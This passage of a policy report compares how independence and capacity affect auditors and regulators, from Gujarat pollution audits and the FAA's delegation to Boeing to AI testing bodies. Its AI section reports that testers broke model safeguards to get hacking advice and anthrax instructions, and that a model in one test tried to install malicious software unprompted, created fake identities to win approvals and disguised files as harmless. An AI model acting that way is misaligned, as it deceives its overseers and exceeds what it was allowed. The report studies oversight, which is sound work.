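The same audit firms reported differently depending on the terms under which they worked, so the difference does not seem to arise simply because the new system attracted better auditors. In the first year, 9 of 42 firms worked under both systems, and in the second year 15 of 34 did. Within the same firm, a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to be reported as legal if the plant was under the new rules, compared with 15 points among all auditors. These firms presumably used much the same people and equipment under both systems.

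This is strong evidence that skill alone does not produce truthful audits, though one result is a little weaker. When Duflo and colleagues subtracted true pollution from reported pollution, the within-firm estimate was 0.15 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). That is similar to the estimate for all auditors, 0.21, but not statistically significant.

### Emissions

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, with a standard error of 0.10. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the small drop in air pollution could be due to chance. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could also be due to chance.

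Pollution could fall without many more plants obeying the law because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. A plant that cuts its discharge from twenty times the legal limit to eight times pollutes much less but still breaks the law.

The regulator's penalties probably explain why those plants responded. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was between 1 and 1.5 times the limit. Plants at more than ten times the limit faced these measures in more than 70% of cases. The new system made honest reports more likely for every plant, but only the worst polluters had much to fear from an honest report. If the regulator had never punished anyone, more honest audits would presumably have changed water pollution very little.

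A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the estimated drop in emissions. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the drop shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings are genuine, because those plants had long records of violations and their other samples were also far above average. The larger figure may well be right.

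### Was it the independence or the money?

The lottery assigned the new rules as a package, so it cannot show which part worked. Testing every combination of the four changes would have meant 16 groups of about 30 plants each, and Duflo and colleagues judged the sample too small even to test the parts separately.

The experiment changed both independence and capacity. Random assignment and payment by someone other than the plant belong under independence, because they took away the plants' control over their auditors. The size of the fee belongs under capacity, because it paid for samples and laboratory work that auditors had been skipping. The repeat measurements also cost money and need a second set of skilled people, but they let somebody check the auditor, which neither independence nor capacity quite describes.

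The parts of the reform took effect at different times, which gives some evidence about their separate effects. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules fell during the first year, probably because the plants were becoming cleaner. It then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay. Apparently auditors whom the plants could not dismiss had still been underreporting pollution, deliberately or through carelessness, until their pay depended on accuracy. However, the jump may also partly reflect the researchers' decisions to assign auditors afresh for the second year and to show them how their first-year readings had scored.

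The repeat measurements may also have had their own effect. Late in the experiment, firms whose clients the colleges had recently visited became more accurate at plants under the old system, where they had previously had no reason to expect a check. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

More money would probably have achieved little without the other changes. An auditor who still depended on the plant for work could have kept the extra money or returned it to the plant as a discount. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. They also point out that audit firms under both systems could use the extra income for all their audits but reported more truthfully only in those done under the new rules.

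If the auditors had been made independent but still paid the old price, they could not have done all of the work, because it costs 40,000 rupees and they would have received 24,000.

The experiment is therefore good evidence against giving more money to an auditor that its client controls. It does not show that independence matters more than capacity, because nobody tried independence without the extra money. It also provides no evidence about what protects an auditor from a minister.

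Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant, including the extra monitoring, the auditors' work and the plants' pollution equipment, and that cleaner air and water brought benefits worth $7,300 per plant. The benefits depend on uncertain estimates of pollution's harm, and the costs exclude the plants' spending on cleanup other than equipment. Even so, on these figures the costs would exceed the benefits only if the benefits were less than a fifth of the estimate. The results could fade after the two years of the study, for instance if the engineering colleges began to collude with the auditors.

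The regulator adopted parts of the reform on 23 January 2015. The non-profit 3ie, which supported the study, describes rules that assign auditors randomly and require their work to be double-checked, but its summary mentions neither the central fund nor pay for accuracy. If plants and auditors still negotiate the fee, the price could fall below the cost of the measurements again. Anyone who cites Gujarat in support of a common fund for AI auditors should therefore make clear that the experiment tested more than the later rules appear to contain.

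### Doubling the number of inspections

The same four economists also tested more frequent inspections in Gujarat, at the same time and partly on the same plants. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, doubled how often the regulator's own inspectors visited a randomly chosen group of plants. The inspectors were state officials, so the plants had no say in hiring them. The regulator also had to assign the extra visits at random instead of sending inspectors where it thought they would do the most good.

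Doubling the number of inspections increased compliance only slightly. The extra visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator planned itself, and Duflo and colleagues suspect this is why they had so little effect. The penalty records from the audit experiment fit that explanation. More than nine in ten of the regulator's actions against plants just above the limit were letters or citations, which demand a response but do not stop production. An extra visit to a mild offender therefore usually gave the plant manager little reason to buy new equipment.

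This experiment also changed two factors at once, the number of visits and how plants were chosen for them. To separate the two, Duflo and colleagues built a model of a regulator that receives a rough signal of each plant's pollution and sends inspectors where it expects them to reduce emissions most. In simulations with this model, inspections targeted by the regulator caused three times more abatement than the same number of random ones.

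The evidence that the extra random visits had a weak effect comes directly from the lottery. The comparison with targeted visits is less certain, because it depends on the model fairly describing how the regulator and the plants behave. Doubling the regulator's own targeted inspections would also not necessarily have worked three times as well as the experiment did, since some plants already receive ten visits a year and an eleventh may add little.

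Whether a rule that removes discretion helps or does harm depends largely on whose discretion it removes. Assigning auditors at random helped in the audit experiment because the plants could no longer choose their own, and they had a strong incentive to pick someone who would not find anything. In the inspection experiment, requiring random inspections did harm because it overrode the judgment of the regulator, which was trying to find the worst polluters and had some idea where they were.

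In Gujarat, the benefit of letting inspectors use their knowledge to choose whom to inspect seems to have outweighed the risk that they would leave some alone, perhaps for a bribe. Reformers sometimes favour random inspections because of that risk. The result gives some support to Fukuyama's view that an agency should have more discretion when it knows what it is doing, although Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator's information about pollution was poor and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

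### Comparing the two experiments

A quick reading of the two experiments would be that independence cut pollution and capacity did not. I don't think the evidence supports this.

The experiments started from different weaknesses. Hired auditors were reporting only about a third of the violations, so honest reports could improve matters a lot. The state inspectors' main difficulty seems to have been knowing where to look, which random visits could not fix. Giving the regulator better sensors, or more staff to use as it liked, would also have raised its capacity and might have had a much larger effect.

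Besides making auditors more independent, the audit experiment gave them a good deal of extra capacity, as the fees and repeat measurements show. The inspection experiment added visits but reduced inspectors' discretion. Comparing the two experiments therefore can't isolate the effect of independence or of capacity, especially since they studied different kinds of examiner.

The outcomes are also hard to compare. In the audit experiment, average pollution fell, but the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. A slight increase in compliance from extra inspections is therefore not obviously worse than what the audit reform achieved on the same measure.

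The two reforms look complementary. Truthful audits could help a regulator identify the dirtiest plants, so that it could send inspectors there and save its harshest penalties for the plants that deserve them. The old audits were little help because they left out most violations.

### A bank supervisor loses its examiners

Bank supervisors check whether lenders are taking more risk than they can survive. In the 1980s, one supervisor suddenly lost staff, which changed its capacity and little else.

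The supervisor was a regional Federal Home Loan Bank, which oversaw thrifts (savings and loan associations, which take deposits and have traditionally made home loans) in several American states. When the bank received orders to move its headquarters from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas as fast as possible, 37 of its 48 supervision employees quit rather than move, according to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*. Only two of the remaining eleven were field agents, and they had to cover almost 500 thrifts across 550,000 square miles.

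Recruitment was slow. In 1986 the national board that oversaw the regional banks brought in 250 supervisory and examination staff from other districts for six weeks of intensive work.

Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, found that the thrifts used the gap to make riskier loans, grow faster and rely more on low-quality forms of capital, the money meant to absorb a lender's losses. They also became more likely to fail. Thrifts in other districts had to follow the same regulations but took on far less extra risk, so differences in the written rules cannot explain the result.

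The regional economy might explain the added risk. A property boom in the affected states could have tempted every lender there, which is the kind of problem Manela had in mind. Two further findings make this less likely. Kandrac and Schlusche report in the 2018 version of their paper that similar lenders under a different supervisor showed none of these patterns, and in the 2017 version that the thrifts stopped adding risk once the outside examiners arrived. To fit both findings, a local boom would have had to affect only the lenders under this supervisor and end when the examiners came.

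The reason for the move, which Bank Director calls capricious and political, is a harder problem. If the people who pushed for the move were close to thrifts that already planned to take more risk, the loss of staff was not accidental in the way a natural experiment requires. Comparing these thrifts with other lenders would not fully solve this, because the other lenders might have had no such plans. It would still be hard to explain why the risk-taking stopped in 1986 unless supervision had some effect.

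A political decision about an office building also shows how closely an agency's capacity can depend on its independence. An agency that controlled its own location and staffing might have kept its examiners, in which case legal protection would have worked entirely by preserving capacity.

The supervisor lost experienced people, including its head of supervision, so we cannot separate the effect of having fewer examiners from the effect of losing their knowledge of local lenders. The size of the shock also limits what we can conclude. Two field agents for nearly 500 thrifts is close to no supervision, so the bad outcome is unsurprising and is weaker evidence about whether an office with 48 people would do better with 60. The rescue was just as extreme, since the 250 visitors outnumbered the original supervision staff by about five to one.

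The failures also cost more, partly because supervisors took longer to close thrifts that were already insolvent. Closing a lender takes staff, so for a supervisor with the power to do it, capacity affects the last step of the three-step model as well as the first.

### Extra attention and alternating supervisors

Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, studied a more ordinary difference in capacity. American supervisors give more attention to the largest banks in their own district. The same bank might be the largest in a district of small banks and only the tenth largest in another, so its rank affects how much attention it gets for reasons that have little to do with how risky it is.

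Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser matched top-ranked banks with similar banks that received less attention from supervisors. The top-ranked banks had less risky loans and less volatile results, and industry downturns affected them less. They did not grow more slowly or make lower profits, so there is no sign that closer supervision simply stopped them from doing business.

This complements the study of the thrifts because it concerns the effect of additional time from supervisors doing their normal jobs. However, matching provides weaker evidence than a lottery because researchers can match banks only on what they can observe. The largest bank in a district may attract the best local borrowers, for example, which would also make its loans safer. Attention also differs from budget, because an agency could give one bank more attention by neglecting another, without increasing its overall capacity.

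Extra attention made banks safer, while extra inspections did little for plants in Gujarat, probably because a supervisor with more time can examine the same bank's books more closely and return to problems it has already found. The random visits in Gujarat mostly went to plants where there was less to find, and where the problems inspectors did find seldom led to a serious penalty.

None of this involves a change in independence. In bank supervision, *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) comes closest. It covers banks that state and federal supervisors take turns examining. Because both supervisors examine the same bank, its size, location and customers cannot easily explain why one treats it more strictly than the other. This avoids the main weakness of comparing countries, or even different banks.

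It does not separate the effects of the different ways in which state and federal supervisors differ. State officials may be closer to local bankers, or answer to politicians who want local businesses to get loans. They may also have fewer examiners, lower pay or less training. An examiner could write a lenient report after seeing a problem and letting it pass, or after missing it entirely. To tell these explanations apart, a state would have to raise its examiners' pay and training to the federal level without changing whom they answer to, or change whom they answer to without spending more on them.

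## Case records of independent regulators short of money or staff

Official inquiries can sometimes explain why one regulator is more lenient than another, while statistics often show only the difference. Investigators read the letters, budget bills and internal emails and question the people involved, so their records can show that control of a budget weakened a regulator's independence, or that a shortage of staff made it rely on the firm it was supposed to check. The records cannot show how often this happens, because inquiries usually follow a disaster and hardly anyone investigates an underfunded regulator whose firms behaved well.

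### The legal guarantee for Europe's data protection authorities

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Each member state has a data protection authority to enforce it, which Article 52 requires to act with "complete independence". The authority's members must stay free of direct and indirect outside influence and may not take instructions from anybody. Each authority chooses its own staff and has a separate public budget, and the state's financial control must not affect its independence. Article 52 also makes capacity a condition of independence by obliging governments to provide the people, money, premises and equipment an authority needs to work effectively.

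The EU's Court of Justice had already interpreted "complete independence" in three cases under an earlier directive. In 2010 it ruled against Germany, where state governments supervised the authorities that policed private companies. The court held that the risk of interference was enough, even without proof that any government had interfered, because an authority that knows a ministry can review its decisions may start deciding cases as the ministry would like. In 2012 it ruled against Austria, where the authority's managing member and staff were civil servants of the Federal Chancellery. In 2014 it ruled against Hungary, which had ended its data protection commissioner's six-year term early by replacing his office with a new body. That ruling came less than six months before the term would have ended.

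These rulings concern control. *GDPR in practice* (2024), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, lists five judgments on which the GDPR's guarantees build, and none was against a government for underfunding an authority. The duty to provide resources is as binding as the rest of Article 52, but a court would find it harder to enforce. A judge can tell whether a government has cut short a fixed term much more easily than whether an authority needs 40 employees or 100.

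### Budgets, staff and delays

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the national authorities coordinate their work, compared their resources in December 2023 and found that budgets had grown between 2020 and 2024 at all but one of the 28 authorities with full figures (EDPB, 2023). The exception was Greece, where the budget fell by 15%. The largest increase was 130%, in Cyprus. Prices in the EU rose by roughly a fifth over those years, so increases of 8% in the Czech Republic and 11% in Hungary were cuts in real terms. Ireland's staff grew from 145 to 260 full-time equivalents.

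In the EDPB's data, most authorities still considered their resources inadequate, with 20 reporting too little funding and 23 too few staff. The average time to close a complaint ranged from two months in Spain to 18 in Romania. Staff numbers explain only part of such differences. France had more employees than Spain in 2023 but took six months on average, and authorities may also differ in what they count as a complaint.

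*GDPR in Practice* (Riehle, 2024) reports that FRA held 70 interviews with representatives of authorities in all 27 member states between June 2022 and June 2023. Interviewees in only six countries thought their authority had enough staff for its compulsory tasks. Authorities in at least eight countries had trouble hiring people who understood both data protection and technology, partly because pay was low and some authorities had to recruit through general civil service competitions. Technical specialists often left for private companies once the authorities had trained them. In two countries, high travel costs confined investigations to the capital.

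The GDPR makes the shortage worse by requiring authorities to respond to every complaint, however trivial. Many authorities told FRA that they therefore put complaints first and had less time for their own investigations. Such an authority is free to investigate any company, but in practice complainants largely decide how it spends its time. The load is also growing. Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, received 40% more complaints in 2025 than in the previous year, according to its *Annual report 2025* (2026).

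Governments can also influence an authority through its budget, without issuing the instructions that Article 52 forbids. In most member states, the authority submits its budget request to the justice ministry or another ministry, which may be able to reduce the total. One country attached the authority's budget to a ministry that runs large databases of sensitive personal data, so the authority had to investigate the people who helped decide its funding. In two countries, the yearly allocation took about two years to arrive.

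Most interviewees nevertheless said that their authority acted independently of government. They had an interest in saying so, and in saying that they needed more money. At two authorities, legal officers told FRA that they couldn't start certain investigations for lack of resources, while their managers thought resources were sufficient. FRA (2024) relied on the authorities' own experience and did not try to assess their enforcement as a whole. The interviews are good evidence of how a shortage affects an office's daily work, but weaker evidence of how much it reduces enforcement across Europe.

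### Ireland and Portugal

Ireland and Portugal have the same legal guarantee but very different resources. The 2025 Irish figures below come from the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The Portuguese figures and both populations come from PPC Land's *Portugal's data watchdog issued just 2 fines in all of 2025* (2026), an article about the Portuguese authority's annual report.

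| | Ireland | Portugal |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 5.4 million | 10.6 million |
| Staff at the end of the year | 295 | 36 |
| Budget | €29.1 million | €3.7 million |
| New cases | 16,160 | 3,201 |
| Number of fines | 4 | 2 |
| Total fines | €530.8 million | €47,000 |

Ireland spends about fifteen times as much per resident, but its authority also leads the EU-wide supervision of technology companies with their European headquarters in Ireland. The two authorities also define cases differently. Ireland's total includes requests for advice, for example, so dividing cases by staff would not show which authority is busier.

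Ireland's Data Protection Commission is still falling behind. New cases rose by 45% in 2025, while the number it concluded rose by 12%, to 11,734. It sent 3,385 cases to its formal complaints process and concluded 2,569 complaints, about two thirds of which dated from before 2025. The commission attributes part of the extra work to people using AI tools to write complaints, which makes the complaints longer and more complicated.

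The Irish authority asked for an extra €10 million for 2026. Records obtained by TheStory.ie and reported in *DPC looked for extra €10 million in funding* (2025) show that the justice minister promised the resources it needed, "subject to budgetary considerations". The government gave it about €3 million extra. The authority also complained that the Department of Public Expenditure had told it to stop recruiting for four to six weeks, in a year when it planned to hire 78 people. Article 52 lets the authority choose its own staff, but another part of government could still stop it from hiring. TheStory.ie does not connect the pause with any investigation, and ordinary control of public spending may well explain it.

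Portugal's authority opened 88 proceedings that could have led to fines, but issued only two fines. It attributes the low number to a lack of specialised staff, procedures that still run on paper, and defects in the law. In September 2025 it asked parliament to let it handle such cases electronically and to settle which court hears appeals. It spent €2.6 million in 2025, less than its initial budget, and 11 people left while it recruited 19. A larger budget would therefore have helped only if the authority could have used it to hire and keep staff.

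A comparison with Spain supports the view that procedure matters. According to PPC Land, Spain's regulator has 189 staff, about the same number per inhabitant as Portugal's 36. It imposed 324 fines in 2025, or about 1.7 per employee, compared with about 0.06 in Portugal. Part of the gap may come from size, since an office of 36 can employ few specialists in the law on penalties.

Fines are a poor measure of success. EDPB's *Clarity in action* (2026) lists 542 fines in Slovakia averaging about €865, while a single €530 million fine against TikTok, for transferring Europeans' data to China, made up nearly all of Ireland's total. TikTok's European headquarters are in Ireland, so Portugal's authority would not have led that case however many people it employed. Ireland and France together accounted for about 88% of the value of all fines in EDPB's table. The French figure may be too high, because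 DLA Piper could not separate French fines under the GDPR from those under other laws in its *GDPR fines and data breach survey 2026* (2026). EDPB also gives two totals for Europe, €1.146 billion in the text and €1.161 billion in the table, and the table's rows add up to the larger one.

An announced fine may also remain unpaid for years. According to noyb, an advocacy group that often brings cases against technology companies, the Irish authority had collected only 0.6% of the fines it had imposed on major companies, because most were under appeal. In some Irish cases, other European authorities had pushed for tougher decisions, so the final fine partly reflects their pressure. A low total of fines could mean that companies obey the law, that nobody is checking, or that the authority prefers to order changes. Portugal's authority issued 480 decisions on data breaches in 2025 and made security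 recommendations instead of imposing fines.

### OFHEO and the power of the purse

In the United States, the budget of the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) was used against its director. Congress created OFHEO in 1992 to supervise Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two privately owned companies that bought home loans from lenders and resold or kept them. Its director had a five-year term. The two companies, not taxpayers, paid for the office through compulsory fees. But Congress decided each year how much OFHEO could collect and spend, whereas the main federal bank regulators set their own budgets. OFHEO would have scored as quite independent of politicians on an index based only on the source of funding.

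The companies had to pay the fee, but they could influence their examiner indirectly by lobbying the legislators who set it. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the 2008 crisis for Congress, found that the two companies spent more than $164 million on lobbying between 1999 and 2008. Armando Falcon, OFHEO's director from 1999 to 2005, told the commission that the office was structurally weak and almost designed to fail.

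OFHEO missed serious faults during these years. In 2003 Freddie Mac disclosed that it had misstated its earnings by billions of dollars, and its own auditors and lawyers had done most of the work of uncovering this. OFHEO then opened a special examination of Fannie Mae's accounts. Its final report, published in May 2006, found that Fannie Mae's senior management had told the company's lobbyists to use their contacts in Congress to interfere with the examination. The lobbyists were to secure a request for an official investigation of OFHEO and wording in a spending bill that would cut its funds until Falcon was replaced.

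This is unusually direct evidence of a budget being used to pressure a regulator, although it comes from the agency under attack. Fannie Mae had disputed the accounting findings. Its chief executive, Franklin Raines, told Congress in October 2004 that the dispute concerned the interpretation of complicated rules, and the company asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to decide. The commission's chief accountant sided with OFHEO on the main points that December. In 2006 Fannie Mae paid $400 million to settle with the two regulators, without admitting or denying their findings. A federal judge later dismissed shareholders' claims against Raines because they had not shown that he intended to deceive them.

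The pressure did not stop the examination, but it came when the Freddie Mac scandal had made it embarrassing to defend the companies. Congress gave OFHEO considerably more money after the scandal. The effect of such pressure in quieter years is harder to trace, because a director who avoids a fight to protect next year's budget leaves no record of it.

The 1992 statute also weakened OFHEO by setting low minimum capital levels and giving it less power to raise them than bank regulators had. Even after its budget grew, OFHEO described both companies as adequately capitalised in July 2008, two months before the government had to take control of them. That same July, Congress replaced OFHEO with a regulator that had stronger powers and could set its own fees without yearly approval. The new law therefore changed independence and powers together, and the companies collapsed so soon afterwards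 that it is impossible to tell how either change would have worked in normal conditions.

### Boeing and the delegation of safety checks

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether a new aircraft is safe enough to fly in the United States. It has never had enough engineers to check every part of every design, so it authorises some manufacturers' employees to check compliance on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these employees individually, but under a system Boeing joined in 2009, the company selected and managed them itself. This resembles the old audit system in Gujarat, where plants chose their own auditors, except that Boeing's examiners were also its employees.

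Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. An early version of MCAS could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised this to 2.5 degrees and let the software act at low speeds.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, and that by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. Key FAA certification engineers told the inspector general that they had not known about the change to MCAS, the aircraft's flight-control software, though some of the agency's flight-test staff had. A panel of aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions concluded in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge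 independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had fewer than 50 people, while about 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the delegated system.

An agency without enough specialists can come to depend on the company it regulates. It delegates checks, and as it delegates more, it sees less of the design and has to rely on the company to point out what has become dangerous. The final report of the House of Representatives' transportation committee, published in September 2020, describes a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees who did checks for the FAA said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% feared consequences if they reported it.

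More engineers would not have solved everything. The same report describes cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected, including one about protecting the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris. Those specialists had found and reported a problem, but the agency was unwilling to act on it. The staff shortage made delegation attractive, but delegating was still a policy choice, and Congress and the industry had pressed the FAA to do more of it because it speeds up certification.

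Deception also played a part. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay over $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge, and admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS. A larger office might have caught this, but the people who decided on pilot training relied on what Boeing told them. Prosecutors charged only one of the two pilots, and a jury later acquitted him.

Investigators disagreed about how much to blame the delegation system. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary reported in January 2020 that the system was generally sound and that the FAA had followed its procedures. The committee recommended improvements but found no reason to think that certifying the MAX as a new type would have led to closer scrutiny. Boeing said that it had learned from the accidents, strengthened its safety organisation and tested the redesigned aircraft extensively.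 The FAA accepted the inspector general's recommendations and said it was already improving its oversight.

The FAA's acting head told the Senate in March 2019 that ending delegation would take roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. Congress kept delegation, but in December 2020 it required the FAA to approve the individual employees who check designs for a manufacturer, and restricted the delegation of safety-critical features until the agency has reviewed them. The new rules restore some of the FAA's control over who checks designs, but the agency still needs enough experts of its own to recognise which features are critical.

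## Public bodies that test and regulate frontier AI

A government that wants to check frontier AI models has the FAA's staffing problem from the start, because AI developers employ most of the people who know how to test them. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to private companies. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models but have no regulatory powers. The European Commission's AI Office can fine developers and restrict their models, but it is still building the facilities to test models itself.

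None of the three has anything like the legal protection of a European data protection authority.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Part of the science ministry; no statute of its own | Part of the Commerce Department; no statute of its own | Commission decision of January 2024; powers come from the AI Act |
| Who appoints and can dismiss the head | The ministry | The Commerce Department, under White House influence | The Commission |
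| Who sets the budget | Treasury and ministry, with parliament's approval | Congress, after a request from the president | EU budget procedure |
| Money | £66 million a year (June 2026) | $10–11 million (fiscal year 2026) | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff (June 2026) | Money for roughly 30 to 40 people (estimate) | 145, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in compliance (July 2026) |
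| Powers over developers | None | None | Can demand information, evaluate models, restrict them and impose fines |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Legal right since 2 August 2026 |
| Publication | Publishes often, but no statute protects this | Had stopped by August 2026 | Commission decides; must protect trade secrets |

### Money and staff

The British figures come from the AI Security Institute. Press reports also mention £240 million and £360 million, which presumably cover several years. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Spent over three years, that would raise the institute's yearly budget by £40 million, or about 60%.

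The American figure is less certain. Congress set aside "up to" $10 million for the centre for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill*. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. *NIST Budget Update*, by NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026), puts the centre's budget at $11.0 million and the president's request for 2027 at $28.0 million, although the same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

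IFP, an American think tank, puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, because the centre is also spending a $10 million loan from a government technology fund over two years. IFP estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $11 million would pay for 31 people and $15 million for 43, with nothing left for computing power.

IFP estimates that the centre needs $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it, or $26 million for a minimal version. The first figure is close to the British institute's budget, but IFP used that institute as one of its benchmarks, so the similarity isn't independent evidence that the British institute is the right size.

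The AI Office looks larger than either, but many of its employees do other work, such as promoting innovation. A Commission official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the safety and compliance teams together have 72 people, about half the total. The Commission has proposed 38 more for enforcement, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

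### What the UK institute has found

The institute's testers have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have examined, according to a May 2026 New York Times feature that The Indian Express ran as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. They broke the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and obtained hacking advice. In another session, they used an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it produced instructions for making anthrax.

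The institute then reports its findings to the developer. Xander Davies, who leads this work, says that companies try to fix the problem and report back. If so, the institute does reasonably well on every step of the three-step model, though the evidence is weakest that developers act on its findings. That evidence comes mostly from the institute's own staff, and without a count of faults and repairs, nobody outside can tell how many problems the companies fixed. The testers also keep finding gaps in new models, so some repairs may not carry over.

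The institute can publish quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because the model was so good at finding security flaws. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Security experts cited them widely. But Anthropic had already declared the model dangerous, so a report that agreed did little to embarrass the company. The institute's breaking of ChatGPT's safeguards in six hours is better evidence that it will publicise findings a developer dislikes.

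Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* (August 2026) describes a later test in which Anthropic's model tried to install malicious software without being told to. The model also created fake identities to get people to approve its actions, and rewrote files to make them look harmless. The researchers stopped the test after about an hour. The institute has no power to approve or ban a model, so it could not have prevented a release.

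### Does capacity make up for the missing statute?

The institute is the best case for the view that a skilled, well-funded body can do without legal independence. It has hired people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, many of whom took a pay cut. It has no statutory protection, yet it has reported critical findings about every major developer it has tested. A Bloomberg columnist in Mint argues that Britain has already built the watchdog AI executives say they want, and that it now needs real authority.

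However, British ministers have had little reason to silence it. The UK is not home to any major AI developer, so bad news about a model usually concerns an American company. The body may look independent because nobody has tried to interfere with it. A better test of its independence would be a finding that embarrassed the government, such as one about a model that a ministry had just bought for public services.

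Ministers have some reasons to stay on good terms with the developers. In February 2025, DSIT's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced both a new name for the institute, until then the AI Safety Institute, and an agreement with Anthropic on AI and economic growth. OpenAI and Microsoft help fund the institute's Alignment Project, which supports research on making AI systems behave as intended, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. techUK's *Budget Bytes* reports that the autumn 2026 Budget included a separate biosecurity programme that will get up to £200 million in credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. None of this support funds the institute's tests of those companies' models, but it gives the government something to lose if relations worsen.

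The renaming also showed how easily a minister can change the institute's priorities without a vote in Parliament. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said its work would not change, but the press release also ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech and announced a team on criminal misuse. Concentrating on weapons and cyberattacks may well have been sensible, since a staff of 100 can't examine everything, but it still means that politicians decide which faults the institute looks for.

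Outsiders would also struggle to notice if the institute suppressed a finding. Its employees work under strict non-disclosure agreements, and the Mint column describes them discussing their worries about new systems behind closed doors. Some confidentiality is unavoidable, because no developer would hand over an unreleased model to people who could talk about it freely. But it means outsiders have to judge the institute's honesty almost entirely from the reports it chooses to publish.

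The British record shows that a body inside a ministry can find serious faults and publish them if it has enough money and good staff, but not what would happen if a minister objected.

### The interruption of access in 2026

By September 2026, the White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. The institute could not solve this problem with money or staff. A letter from the institute, quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, confirmed that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

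Accounts differ on how far the restriction went. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* states that the Trump administration had blocked non-US testing bodies from getting such models. British ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When reporters asked whether access would last, he said a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

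Legal independence from British ministers would not have solved the problem either, since the pressure came from a foreign government and reached the institute through the companies. The institute's closeness to the British government may even have helped. Narayan said the government had spent weeks working with Washington and the developers to retain access, including at a meeting in Scotland hosted by the king. An independent agency could have asked for such help, but a government might have made less effort for an agency it did not control.

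A law requiring developers to submit models for testing before selling them in Britain would have been more relevant, although a company caught between American and British orders might still delay its British release. In August, Narayan had said he would consider regulation to force testing before deployment if it became necessary. His October speech included plans for reporting AI incidents, but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that it contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Less than two weeks later, the government announced the extra £120 million, which gave its testing institute more capacity even though the institute's weakness in the recent episode had been legal.

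### The US centre's changes of mission

The Biden administration set up the American body in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new mission was to be the industry's main point of contact in government and to concentrate on national security. In the Commerce Department's announcement, Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". As in Britain, a minister could change the body's name and mission without a vote in the legislature.

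Testing continued after the change. In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the secretary's directions. It said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none, which lets testers see what a model can do without having to break its defences.

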